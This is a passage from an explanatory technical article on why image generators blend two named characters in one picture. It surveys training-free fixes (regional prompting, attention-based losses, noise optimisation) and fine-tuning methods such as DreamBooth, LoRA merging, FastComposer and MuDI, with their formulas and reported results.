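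The Obama test does not clearly support the claim either. Jackie Chan's features took over, although Obama probably appears in more captions. The guide's other suggestion, that distinctive features dominate, remains possible. Nobody seems to have counted the pictures of each man and compared the totals with the results.

### Pictures of the two together

There is stronger evidence that errors depend on how often two subjects appear together in the training data than on how often each appears. In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained models on scenes that each contained two of ten kinds of realistic object. They left some pairs out of the training data but included every object. As they withheld more pairs, accuracy stayed high for the pairs in the training data but fell steeply for the others. The models often drew only one object, or the wrong second one.

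New colour pairings were easier, and most errors were close, such as a reddish shade instead of purple. Names are probably more like the objects than the colours, since each name implies a whole appearance.

Results for real prompts are consistent with this. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) compares failures on prompts that describe one thing acting on another. Of six failures for relations that appeared at most three times in the training data, five showed only one of the two things. Of six failures for common relations, four showed both things and two showed only the first. These samples are small and selected. They also concern missing subjects, so the rarity of a pair may explain why a subject goes missing better than it explains blending.

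*DOS* (2025) includes a larger comparison. For each pair of objects, it takes the captions that mention at least one of them and measures the share that mention both. This share is much lower for pairs whose usual backgrounds differ, which generators often get wrong, than for pairs with similar backgrounds. But the difference in backgrounds might itself cause the failures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of co-occurrence.

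Generators can also draw pairs that they have rarely or never seen. Ghosh and colleagues searched LAION-5B, the source of most of Stable Diffusion's training pictures, for a dog with a potted plant. They didn't find one, but Stable Diffusion drew the pair without trouble. LAION-5B very likely does include such a picture, since it has 5.85 billion pictures and the search used CLIP, which is poor at handling combinations. Still, the pair must be rare in the data compared with dogs and potted plants separately.

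If co-occurrence matters, Batman and Superman should be easier to generate together without blending than Batman and Spider-Man, because Batman and Superman share films and comics, while Spider-Man belongs to a rival publisher. The user reports don't include that comparison.

More pictures of the pair might not help much, however, because models seem to learn names poorly from group pictures. Verma and colleagues looked at people whom Stable Diffusion drew poorly despite plenty of training pictures. One was Cacee Cobb, who had 706 pictures, nearly twice the threshold for celebrities, but was alone in only six. The researchers suspect that other people in a picture make it harder for a model to link the name to the right face, though they didn't test this. A caption with two names doesn't show which face belongs to which name, so the model has to learn that from other pictures. This should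 be easy for Batman, as there are many pictures of him alone.

Captions can also mention people or art styles that the picture doesn't show. On average, Verma and colleagues found the person or art style in only 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned it. Some captions name Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, but the pictures don't show her. When a caption names two people and the picture shows only one, training rewards the model for leaving the other out.

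## 2022 onward: fixes applied while the image is being generated

Retraining Stable Diffusion on better pictures costs more than most researchers can spend. Since 2022, researchers have instead proposed many fixes that leave the model's weights unchanged and alter the calculations that turn noise into a picture. Some make a separate noise prediction for each character. Others measure the model's attention during the early steps and adjust the latent until each name is matched to part of the picture.

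### One prediction per character

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, split the prompt into parts, such as "Batman" and "Superman". At every step the network makes one prediction for each part and one without any prompt, and the program combines them:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t \mid c_i) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big)$$

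Here x_t is the noisy picture (in Stable Diffusion, the latent), c_i is part i of the prompt, and w_i sets that part's strength. With a single part, this is ordinary guidance, where w is commonly 7.5. Each extra part adds a guidance term.

The formula comes from probability theory. Liu and colleagues assumed that, once the picture is fixed, whether it fits one part tells you nothing more about whether it fits the other. It follows that

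$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) \propto p(x)\,\frac{p(x \mid c_1)}{p(x)}\,\frac{p(x \mid c_2)}{p(x)}$$

Each fraction measures how much more likely the picture x is with that part of the prompt than without it. Apart from a scale factor, the network's noise prediction points toward less probable pictures, so subtracting it makes the picture more probable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the first formula with every w equal to 1.

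The method therefore favours pictures that fit both "Batman" and "Superman" well. A picture of the two men side by side fits both, but a picture of one man with a cowl and an S on his chest may too, and the formula has no term for the number of men.

Splitting the prompt closes two of the routes by which features leak. The text encoder processes each name alone, so the vector for "Superman" contains nothing from "Batman", and no patch has to divide its cross-attention between the names. But both guidance terms still act on every patch. If the Batman term pushes the latent at some patch one unit towards black and the Superman term pushes it one unit towards blue, then with both weights at 7.5 the patch moves 7.5 units in each direction.

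The two terms probably compete for the same patches quite often, because either name alone tends to produce one man in the middle of the picture. This fits the failures Liu and colleagues found when combining sentences, which usually happened when the objects were in the centre. They describe one result as a "dog-fur and sofa-shape object".

"Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models" mainly tests its method on computer-generated scenes. Each training label gave the position of one object, and the model was then asked for several positions at once. All the requested positions contained an object in 59% of pictures for two positions and 31% for three, against 28% and 7% for the best competing method. But each label stated where its object belonged, so the predictions were about different places from the start. The test therefore avoided the difficulty with names such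 as "Batman", which include no position.

Composable Diffusion did badly with ordinary prompts. In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts such as "a cat and a dog", and it tended to put a dog's face on a cat's body or the reverse. They used a second program to caption the pictures and scored how well the captions matched the prompts, with 1 being a perfect match. For pairs of animals, Composable Diffusion scored 0.692, worse than the 0.767 for unmodified Stable Diffusion.

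### Regional prompting

An obvious improvement is to tell each guidance term where to act. Regional prompting multiplies each term by a mask M_i, a grid with a 1 in every cell where part i belongs and a 0 elsewhere:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, M_i \odot \big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t \mid c_i) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell. For "Batman on the left, Superman on the right", Stable Diffusion's latent is 64 cells wide. Batman's mask is 1 in columns 1 to 32 and 0 in the rest, and Superman's mask is the opposite. Write ε for the prediction without a prompt and ε_B and ε_S for the predictions with each name. A cell in column 10 then gets

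$$\epsilon + 7.5 \times 1 \times (\epsilon_B - \epsilon) + 7.5 \times 0 \times (\epsilon_S - \epsilon) = \epsilon + 7.5\,(\epsilon_B - \epsilon)$$

which is ordinary guidance for a picture of Batman. A cell in column 50 gets the same with ε_S in place of ε_B. The Superman term can no longer put an S on the left-hand chest.

Masking suits named characters particularly well because it confines every feature the model associates with a name, including those not in the prompt. Nobody has to list the emblem or the cape.

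Bar-Tal, Yariv and colleagues (2023), in *MultiDiffusion*, arrived at nearly the same method in a different way. Their program carries out a full denoising step Φ for each prompt and then looks for the single new latent that lies closest to all of them, counting each step only inside its own mask. The solution is an average:

$$\Psi(J_t) = \frac{\sum_i M_i \odot \Phi(J_t \mid y_i)}{\sum_j M_j}$$

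J_t is the current latent and y_i is the prompt for region i. With the left and right masks above, every cell belongs to exactly one region, so no averaging happens and the result amounts to masked guidance. If the masks overlap, each cell in the overlap gets half of each region's step, and the original problem returns in that strip.

Each region's prediction covers the whole picture before it is masked, so the "Batman" prediction may put him in the centre, where the mask would cut him in half. For the first 20% of the steps, MultiDiffusion replaces everything outside a region with a plain colour before computing that region's prediction, which makes the network more likely to fit the subject inside. After that, it gives the network the full latent again so that shadows and blur match across the regions.

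Self-attention over the full latent connects the two men again, so the Batman prediction for a cell on the left uses information from cells on the right, where Superman is forming. *Isolated Diffusion* (2024) includes pictures made by MultiDiffusion with one rough mask on the left and one on the right. Some merge the two subjects into one, and others draw them in clashing styles. The paper promotes a rival method and doesn't count such failures, so its pictures prove only that merging can happen. The rival method fills the other subject's region with random noise while it denoises each subject.

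A stricter approach blocks the connections. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Training-free Regional Prompting for Diffusion Transformers*, adapted regional prompting to the joint attention of FLUX.1-dev. They divided the operation into four parts and restricted each of them:

- Image patches take in information only from the prompt for their own region.
- Text tokens take in information only from the image patches in their own region.
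- The tokens of one regional prompt take in nothing from the tokens of another.
- Image patches take in nothing from image patches in another region.

For the two heroes, this closes every route inside the attention layers. It also leaves the two halves of the picture with nothing in common, so a visible seam can appear between them. The program therefore computes a second latent from a description of the whole scene, without the restrictions, and mixes the two:

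$$z_{\text{mixed}} = \beta\, z_{\text{whole}} + (1-\beta)\, z_{\text{split}}$$

Here z_whole is the unrestricted latent, z_split is the restricted one, and β is a number between 0 and 1.

Raising β hides the seams between regions but gives more influence to the unrestricted latent, so each region follows its own prompt less closely. If the description of the whole scene is "Batman and Superman shaking hands", the two characters can blend in that latent in all the usual ways. Chen, Xu and colleagues chose β by hand for every picture, along with the number of steps and the set of layers to restrict. They report that good settings become harder to find as the number of regions grows. They show sample pictures, such as a red, a blue and a yellow car racing, but didn't measure how often the method succeeds.

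Regional prompting also needs a layout, which the user can draw or a language model can plan. In *Mastering Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2024), a multimodal language model (one that handles pictures as well as text) rewrites the prompt, splits it into regional descriptions, and divides the picture into rectangles. The rectangles don't overlap, because combining latents in overlapping areas had caused conflicts in earlier methods. Chen, Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write their regional prompts.

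Regional prompting is harder to use when the characters touch. When Batman and Superman shake hands, their fingers interlock, so a straight border has to cut through the handshake or assign all of it to one man. The prompt is also hard to split, because "shaking hands" describes neither man on his own. If the prompt for the left half is "Batman shaking hands", the model may squeeze a second person into that half. A user could name both men in both prompts, but then both names would again influence every patch. These problems are small when the two heroes stand apart, and regional prompting is then the most direct fix that needs no retraining. None of these works measured how often its method succeeded with named characters.

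### Attend-and-Excite

Chefer and colleagues wanted a fix that needed no layout, and they started with missing subjects rather than mixed ones. They reasoned that Superman won't appear if no patch gives much attention to the word "Superman", and nothing in Stable Diffusion guarantees that one will. Their method, Attend-and-Excite, checks at each early step whether any patch does, and changes the latent if none does.

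The software first runs the network on the current latent and averages the cross-attention weights over all heads and layers that work on a 16-by-16 grid of patches. It discards the weight of the start-of-text marker, which always gets a large share, and applies softmax again to the remaining tokens. It then smooths each subject's map by mixing every patch slightly with its neighbours. Without smoothing, a single patch could satisfy the check, and in one example a dog-shaped silhouette passed it although the picture contained no complete dog.

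The loss depends on the highest value in each subject's map:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max_{s}\big(1 - \max_{x,y} A_s[x,y]\big)$$

A_s is the map for subject s. Suppose that the highest value is 0.7 for "Batman" and 0.2 for "Superman" (invented numbers). The two terms are 0.3 and 0.8, so the loss is 0.8, and it comes entirely from Superman. The software then changes the latent to reduce it:

$$z_t' = z_t - \alpha_t \nabla_{z_t} \mathcal{L}$$

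The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so moving the latent the opposite way lowers it. The step size α starts at 20 and falls towards 10. If Superman's highest value rises above Batman's, the next update targets Batman's.

Stable Diffusion takes 50 steps, and these updates stop after 25, because later changes no longer move the subjects and only add flaws. At steps 0, 10 and 20, the software repeats the update, up to 20 times, until every subject's highest value reaches 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The updates increase the time to generate a picture from 5.6 seconds to between 9.7 and 15.4 seconds.

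Chefer and colleagues combined 12 animals, 12 objects and 11 colours into 66 prompts with two animals, 66 with two coloured objects, and 144 with an animal and a coloured object. They made 64 pictures per prompt with each method, using the same seeds. On the caption comparison, Attend-and-Excite scored 0.806 for pairs of animals, against 0.767 for Stable Diffusion, and the gains for the other two groups were similar.

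In a user study for Attend-and-Excite, 65 people chose the set of pictures that best matched each of 30 prompts. For pairs of animals, Attend-and-Excite got 90.7% of the votes, Stable Diffusion got 2.3%, and Composable Diffusion got none. These are shares of votes, so a method could score highly and still often produce incorrect pictures if its rivals did so more often.

Attend-and-Excite makes each subject more likely to appear, but it does little to keep two subjects apart. The loss uses only the highest value from each subject's attention map and ignores the other 255 patches. After the softmax, the weights at each patch add up to 1, so "Batman" and "Superman" can't both reach 0.8 on the same patch, but they can on two different patches of the same man. A hybrid with high attention to "Batman" on his head and to "Superman" on his chest therefore satisfies the loss.

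*A-STAR* (2023) shows through examples that Stable Diffusion may draw only one of two subjects when attention to both subjects' words is strong in the same region. The method adds one loss to reduce overlap between the subjects' attention maps and another to stop a subject's attention from fading during generation.

When the text encoder splits a word such as "sombrero" into several tokens, one token usually carries most of the attention, and the user has to find out which. Users will likely have to do this for many character names. Chefer and colleagues also found that images of things that rarely occur together, such as an elephant and a sombrero, tended to look less realistic, sometimes like paintings. Pictures of Batman and Spider-Man together might have the same problem.

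### SynGen and the grammar of a prompt

SynGen, the method in Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, steers unrelated words toward different parts of the image. It first runs the prompt through a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to find each noun and its modifiers. In "a pink sunflower and a yellow flamingo", the parser pairs "pink" with "sunflower" and "yellow" with "flamingo".

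During the first 25 of 50 steps, SynGen updates the latent in the same way as Attend-and-Excite, but with a different loss. The first part is small when the attention maps of each modifier m and its noun n match:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}} = \sum_{\text{pairs } (m,n)} D(A_m, A_n)$$

The sum runs over every pair of a modifier and its noun in the prompt, and D is the distance between their maps, A_m and A_n. To compute the distance, the software scales each map to add up to 1 and applies the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The second part moves each pair away from every other word in the prompt:

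$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{push}} = -\sum_{\text{pairs } (m,n)} \; \underset{u \,\in\, U_n}{\text{average}} \; \frac{D(A_m, A_u) + D(A_n, A_u)}{2}$$

U_n contains every word in the prompt except the noun n and its modifiers. The minus sign means that larger distances lower the loss.

Rassin and colleagues had people check every colour or other modifier in the pictures. The first group of prompts in the table came from Chefer and colleagues' test. The second was harder, with up to three modifiers per noun, such as "a blue furry spotted bird". All figures are percentages.

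| Prompts | Method | Modifier on the right thing | Modifier on a wrong thing | Subjects missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 with colours | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59 | 69 | 21 |
| | Attend-and-Excite | 82 | 64 | 1 |
| | SynGen | 95 | 24 | 3 |
| 200 with more modifiers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48 | 30 | 26 |
| | Attend-and-Excite | 52 | 32 | 11 |
| | SynGen | 75 | 19 | 16 |

The first two columns can add up to more than 100, because a colour can land on both its own object and another one. Attend-and-Excite nearly eliminated missing subjects in the first group, but colours landed on the wrong things almost as often as before, which confirms the weakness of its loss. SynGen cut those colour errors by about two thirds.

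The heat maps of Tang and colleagues left open whether overlapping attention causes the failures or results from them. SynGen changes the latent specifically to reduce overlap between unrelated words, and the pictures improve, which is better evidence that overlap causes some of the failures. But changing the latent also alters everything the network does afterwards, so the improvement could have other causes.

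SynGen takes about 9.8 seconds to generate a picture instead of 4, and continuing its updates for all 50 steps makes more of the pictures blurry. When a prompt has many modifiers, SynGen tends to draw more subjects than requested.

SynGen has no effect on the image for the prompt "Batman and Superman". Both parts of its loss sum over modifier-noun pairs, and this prompt has none because neither name has a modifier. The loss and its gradient are therefore always zero, so SynGen never changes the latent and the user gets the same picture as from Stable Diffusion. Rassin and colleagues left out the prompts with two animals for this reason, so their results don't cover the prompts closest to two named characters.

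SynGen may handle two-word names differently. The parser treats a noun that modifies another noun as a modifier, like "treasure" in "treasure map", and it would probably treat "Barack" as a modifier of "Obama". SynGen would then pull "Barack" and "Obama" together and push both away from "Jackie" and "Chan". Adding a modifier to a one-word name should have a similar effect. With "caped Superman and Batman", the loss would tie "caped" to "Superman" and also push "Superman" away from "Batman". Both predictions follow from the formula, but nobody seems to have tested them.

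### Self-attention and the starting noise

All these losses act on cross-attention, whereas features can also pass directly between similar patches through self-attention. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INITNO*, added a term for this. Their software finds the patch that responds most strongly to each subject's name, one for the apple and one for the pear in their example. It then compares the two patches' self-attention maps, which record where in the picture each patch gets its information:

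$$f = \frac{\sum_{x,y} \min\big(A_1[x,y],\, A_2[x,y]\big)}{\sum_{x,y} \big(A_1[x,y] + A_2[x,y]\big)}$$

Two maps with no overlap score 0, and two identical maps score 0.5. Guo and colleagues treat anything above 0.3 as a conflict. In their failed picture, the maps for the apple and the pear overlapped heavily, and the two fruits blended together.

INITNO measures the conflict between subjects at the first step and changes the starting noise instead of repeatedly adjusting the latent. It shifts the mean and spread of the noise until the conflict score is low and every subject gets enough cross-attention, with a penalty for moving too far from ordinary random noise. If 50 updates aren't enough, it draws new noise and starts again, up to five times. INITNO was motivated by a weakness of Attend-and-Excite, whose best step size varies from seed to seed. Steps that are too small leave the fault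 in place, and steps that are too large distort the picture.

In Guo and colleagues' apple and pear example, the self-attention term separated the fruits. A similar term that compared cross-attention maps, like the one in A-STAR, didn't work satisfactorily, and they suspect that inaccurate text vectors from CLIP were the cause. This is slight evidence that similar subjects mix through self-attention even when methods try to keep their words apart, which would matter a great deal for similar characters such as two caped heroes.

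In INITNO's user study, 12 people with expertise in image processing answered 20 questions each, choosing among the outputs of seven methods. INITNO received 63% of the votes, Attend-and-Excite 14%, and Stable Diffusion 4%. A year earlier, Attend-and-Excite had received 91% for pairs of animals in Chefer and colleagues' study. These vote shares can't be compared because the prompts and competing methods differed, and the researchers in each study tested their own method. INITNO more than doubled the time per picture, from 8.3 to 18.9 seconds.

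Dahary and colleagues' Bounded Attention method acts more directly on self-attention by restricting which patches can exchange information while the image is being generated.

### Proposals from 2026

Researchers were still proposing fixes of this kind in mid-2026. *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 still struggle with prompts such as "a man riding a bicycle and a woman walking a dog". Its method encodes the two halves of the prompt separately, amplifies the strongest components of each half's vectors, and puts the result back into the vectors for the full prompt. It also updates the latent in the early steps. If the prompt is only two names, each half is just a name. Clean vectors did little to reduce mixtures in the earlier animal test, so repairing the text vectors alone would probably not be enough to keep the two characters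 separate.

CoBind (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) combines most of the ideas above and adds a schedule. A parser turns the prompt into a graph of subjects, attributes and relations. During roughly the first 30% of the steps, CoBind updates the latent so that every subject appears in the right arrangement. From there to 70%, it concentrates on attaching attributes to their subjects. It leaves the last 30% to the unmodified model, which fills in textures and fine detail. CoBind also weakens the attribute and relation updates as the picture comes to match the prompt, to avoid distorting a picture that is already correct.

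CoBind can express a layout without a mask. For "Batman to the left of Superman", it computes the centre of each name's attention map and uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{left} = \max\big(0,\; \mu_B - \mu_S + m\big)$$

where μ_B and μ_S are the horizontal positions of the two centres and m is the smallest acceptable gap. Suppose the picture is 1 unit wide, Batman's centre is at 0.55, Superman's is at 0.45, and m is 0.2 (invented numbers). The loss is 0.3, and it falls to zero once Batman is at least 0.2 to the left of Superman. This fixes only the order of the centres, so the figures can still touch, but it also doesn't stop one man's features from spreading over the other.

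Another term penalises overlap between the attention maps of two subjects. It doesn't need modifiers, so it applies to prompts like "Batman and Superman", where SynGen has nothing to act on. Its weight is 0.35, compared with 1.00 for making each subject appear and 1.20 for binding attributes. If the parser fails on a prompt, CoBind drops the overlap term and only makes sure that each subject appears, which leaves it with the same weakness as Attend-and-Excite.

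How well CoBind works is unknown. Chen, Caldwell and colleagues write in their introduction that the exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed", and parts of the results section describe what the discussion should report once the results are in. The scores in the tables therefore can't count as measurements. The planned tests use Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, which have separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention instead, so steering methods of this kind need to be adapted to work with them.

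CoBind's expected failures follow from its design. When two subjects look alike, their attention maps may merge in the early steps, before the method can separate them. CoBind also has no good way to describe contact such as holding, because its losses can express it only through positions, distances and overlaps. A handshake between Batman and Superman involves both problems.

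## 2023 onward: characters taught to a model by fine-tuning

Fixes applied during generation can't help with a character the model has never learned. If the hero comes from the user's own comic, Stable Diffusion hasn't learned the hero's appearance, so the fixes have nothing to attach to the right figure. Users handle this by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a few pictures of the character. Two characters that each come out well alone often come out badly together, partly for the reasons that apply to Batman and Superman and partly because the added training for one interferes with what the model learned about the other.

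### DreamBooth and LoRA

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) taught generators a new subject, such as somebody's dog, from three to five photographs. Every photograph was captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare token. The word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about how dogs sit and run. An ordinary word such as "special" works less well as [V], because training first has to undo its existing meaning. A random string of letters can fail too, since the tokenizer may split it into single letters, which the model already associates with many things. According to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024), the earliest version for Stable Diffusion used "sks", which is still common.

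A few hundred steps of this training can damage the word "dog", so that the model starts to forget what other dogs look like. DreamBooth counters this with a second term in the loss:

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \text{"a [V] dog"})\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, t, \text{"a dog"})\|^2$$

The first term uses the photographs. The second uses about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs that the model generated before fine-tuning, and its weight, λ, is usually 1. Training takes about five minutes for Stable Diffusion on one data-centre graphics processor.

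The DreamBooth test set contained 21 objects and 9 pets or other live subjects, each generated without the others. The paper compared DreamBooth with Textual Inversion, which trains only a new token vector and leaves the network unchanged. People chose DreamBooth's pictures as more faithful to the subject 68% of the time and Textual Inversion's 22%.

DreamBooth changes the whole network, so every new character requires another full copy, which is *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026)'s main complaint about it. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is much smaller. It leaves each weight matrix W as it was and adds a change D, stored as the product of two thin matrices:

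$$W + D, \qquad D = PR$$

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 4, P has 4 columns and R has 4 rows, so together they hold 8,000 numbers. Users can download a LoRA for one character, load it into the model, and remove it later.

### Why two added characters interfere

Suppose a user has one LoRA for Anna and one for Ben, two heroes of the same comic, and loads both. Each affected matrix becomes W + D_A + D_B. Let x be the features of a patch that should show Anna. The layer computes

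$$(W + D_A + D_B)\,x = (W + D_A)\,x + D_B\,x$$

The first term on the right is what the layer would produce with Anna's LoRA alone, which is what the user wants. The second is an error that Ben's LoRA adds. The matrix is the same for every patch, so the layer can't apply D_B only where Ben is.

The error would vanish if D_B x were zero. Since D_B x = P_B(R_B x), that happens when x matches none of the few patterns in the rows of R_B, but training on Ben did little to keep those patterns from matching Anna. At most, the second term of DreamBooth's loss trained the LoRA to leave ordinary people unchanged when the prompt lacks Ben's rare word, and a prompt for both heroes includes that word.

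Similar characters should interfere more. Write x = x_B + δ, where x_B is the matching patch on Ben and δ is the difference between them. Then

$$D_B\,x = D_B\,x_B + D_B\,\delta$$

If Anna and Ben have nearly the same build and costume, δ is small, and Anna's patch receives almost all of the change that makes a patch look like Ben. The same problem occurs with tokens in the layers that process the prompt.

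Xia (2026), in *MORE*, measured interference among LoRAs for pets, toys and household objects in FLUX.1-dev. On the words naming one subject, the LoRAs for nine other subjects together produced a median of 7.9 times the output energy (the squared size of the output) of the subject's own LoRA. With nineteen others, the median was 17.0 times. If the energies simply add, each unrelated LoRA responded almost as strongly as the right one. All of these LoRAs used the same rare word, "sks", which probably made the interference worse, but LoRAs shared online often have this flaw too.

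Averaging the changes, using W + ½D_A + ½D_B, halves the error, but it also halves the change that makes Anna look like Anna. With ten characters, each would keep only a tenth of its change.

### Merging so that each character's outputs survive

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Mix-of-Show*, merged LoRAs by matching outputs. Their software runs the model with Anna's LoRA alone and records the inputs X_A that reach each layer, then does the same for Ben. For each layer it looks for one matrix M that reproduces both sets of outputs as closely as possible:

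$$\min_M \; \|(W + D_A)X_A - M X_A\|^2 + \|(W + D_B)X_B - M X_B\|^2$$

The method doesn't need the original photographs, because the model generates the inputs itself. Merging 14 subjects took about 30 minutes.

A single matrix can treat Anna and Ben differently only if their inputs differ. If both have the same input vector x at a layer, the best M gives Wx + ½(D_A x + D_B x), which is averaging again. Gu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRAs have this problem because they store most of a character's appearance in the weights and leave the vector for the name fairly generic. Two men's names then produce similar inputs, even though the intended outputs are very different. Gu and colleagues' variant, ED-LoRA, trains two tokens per character, one starting from random values and one from a class word such as "man", and gives each token separate vectors for different layers. The name's vectors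 then hold more of the character's appearance.

Their test included Harry Potter, Hermione, Thanos, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, with 14 to 17 training pictures of each. They generated 1,000 pictures per character before and after merging, and used CLIP to measure how similar they were to the training pictures. The unmodified model, prompted with only a class word, scored 0.471.

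| Method | Character's LoRA alone | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, averaged | 0.761 | 0.555 |
| ED-LoRA, averaged | 0.802 | 0.634 |
| ED-LoRA, outputs matched | 0.802 | 0.770 |

Averaging ordinary LoRAs erased about 70% of their gain over the unmodified model. With ED-LoRA and matched outputs, the loss was about 10%. Averaging ordinary LoRAs lowered the score by 0.086 for cats, dogs, furniture and a vase, less than half the 0.206 drop for people and fictional characters.

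Each test prompt asked for only one named character, so these figures measure how well the model preserves a character after the others are merged into the same weights, which is mostly a matter of drift. They don't measure how often Harry Potter and Thanos blend in one picture.

Matching outputs doesn't solve that problem, because patches can still take in information from both names. For pictures with several characters, Gu and colleagues added a form of regional prompting. The user supplies a pose or sketch and marks a region for each character, and the cross-attention output inside that region comes from that character's own prompt. In their example, all three people came out correctly with this step. Without it, their identities mixed and a red dress appeared on the wrong person. Some features still crossed between regions through the prompt that describes the whole scene. The evidence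 for group pictures is a set of examples, with no count of failures.

### Training attention to stay on one person

Regional prompting restricts attention while the model generates the picture. *FastComposer* (Xiao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the model to restrict attention on its own. The method fine-tunes Stable Diffusion once, on photographs of people. A user can then add a new person with a single photograph and no further training, as in later models that take reference images.

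FastComposer takes a prompt such as "a man and a man" and two photographs, and combines the vector for each "man" with features that CLIP's image encoder extracts from the matching photograph. Xiao and colleagues plotted the cross-attention of a model trained without any restriction on it, and found that the tokens for both people often acted on the same figure. In one failed picture, Newton looked like Einstein.

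They had segmentation software outline every person in the training pictures, and added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{loc} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\text{mean of } A_j \text{ outside person } j \;-\; \text{mean of } A_j \text{ inside person } j\Big)$$

A_j is the attention map of person j's token, and m is the number of people. If Einstein's token has an average weight of 0.5 on Einstein's patches and 0.3 elsewhere (invented numbers), his part of the loss is −0.2. It would be −1 if every patch on Einstein attended only to his token and no other patch attended to it. Training therefore rewards the model for keeping Einstein's token off Newton. The outlines are needed only in training, so the user doesn't have to draw a layout.

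FastComposer also leaves the photographs out of the early steps, so that the words of the prompt can determine the layout. It uses the photographs in the last 60% to 80% of the steps. Without this delay, the pictures copied the photographs and did not follow the rest of the prompt.

In a test with one person per picture, FastComposer preserved identity better than DreamBooth (51.4% against 27.3%), using one photograph instead of five and about 2 seconds instead of 18 minutes. This test can't measure blending, and the evidence that the new term prevents it comes from attention maps and sample pictures. The results are for real human faces, and the model wasn't trained on costumes like a comic hero's. The term also doesn't restrict self-attention, through which one costume could still affect another.

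### Training on both subjects at once

Another explanation for blending is that the fine-tuned model was never trained to draw its new subjects together. DreamBooth can teach one model both a Corgi and a Chow Chow, but from separate photographs. Jang, Jo and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion XL in *Identity Decoupling for Multi-Subject Personalization of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) and got Corgis with Chow Chow ears.

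An earlier method, Cut-Mix, put photographs of the two subjects side by side in one training picture. The model then tended to draw a vertical line between the subjects, and similar subjects still blended. Jang and colleagues' method, MuDI, uses software to cut each subject out of its background, then pastes two cut-outs onto a blank picture at random sizes and positions. The caption is "A photo of [V1] and [V2], simple background", which helps the model treat the blank background as separate from the subjects. MuDI applies this to 30% of the training examples.

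The cut-outs are allowed to overlap. Without overlap, neighbouring subjects mixed or one went missing, so training on figures in contact seems to matter. The method might therefore be able to draw a handshake, although none of the tests required one.

MuDI also replaces broad class words with specific ones, such as "dog" with "Weimaraner". It starts generation from noise that contains a faint version of the pasted cut-outs, which gives each subject a place from the first step. The faint cut-outs alone do not prevent mixing. When Jang and colleagues gave them to a model without the special training, it still mixed a Corgi with a Chow Chow, although it could already draw both breeds.

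To measure mixing, they needed a better score than average similarity to the reference photographs, because a hybrid resembles both subjects. Their score, Detect-and-Compare, first finds the subjects in the picture, and gives 0 if the number is wrong. It then builds a table S of similarities between each drawn subject and each reference, and compares it with a table S* of similarities among the references themselves:

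$$\text{score} = 1 - \sum_{i,j}\big(S^*_{ij} - S_{ij}\big)^2$$

Suppose that photographs of the same dog have a similarity of 0.8 and photographs of the two different dogs 0.3 (invented numbers, like the rest of this example):

- In a good picture, each drawn dog has 0.7 with its own reference and 0.3 with the other. The score is 1 − 2 × 0.1² = 0.98.
- In a picture of two hybrids, every similarity is 0.55. The score is 1 − 4 × 0.25² = 0.75.
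- In a picture with the first dog twice, both rows of the table are 0.7 and 0.3. The score is 1 − (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.58.

The average similarity is 0.50 for the good picture and 0.55 for the hybrids, so the simpler measure would score the hybrids higher. On 1,600 generated pictures, Detect-and-Compare matched human judgements more closely than the simpler measures did.

The main test used eight pairs of similar subjects, mostly animals and objects, with 400 pictures per method. MuDI scored 0.637, Cut-Mix 0.432 and DreamBooth 0.371. Without the cut-out training, MuDI fell to 0.475. Human raters found that MuDI kept the two subjects distinct about twice as often as Cut-Mix. It still struggled with two brown teddy bears, and with more than three subjects it sometimes drew the same one twice. Superheroes may cause similar trouble because, like the teddy bears, they share a shape and differ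 only in details.

Jang and colleagues also tested Mix-of-Show with two subjects in one picture, which the Mix-of-Show paper had not measured. It scored 0.367 on Stable Diffusion 2, in part because its pictures often left out a subject. When the researchers also supplied outlines of the subjects, it scored 0.688, about the same as MuDI's 0.692, but the backgrounds were often blurry or the picture didn't match the prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, controlling regions through cross-attention frequently failed. The researchers attribute this to the model's additional text input, which bypasses cross-attention.

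MuDI needs training for each new pair of characters, which is a drawback for people who collect LoRAs. Jang and colleagues shortened the training by merging existing LoRAs with Mix-of-Show's method and then training on cut-outs for 200 to 300 steps. In their example, this separated an otter character and a monster character that the merged model had mixed. This single example is the closest the test comes to two cartoon characters.

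### Applying each character's weights only where they belong

Another solution suggested by the algebra is never to use D_A and D_B in the same calculation. *MultiCompose* (Zhang, Zhao and Gao, 2026) does this in Stable Diffusion XL. It separately trains a small set of changes to the network for each subject.

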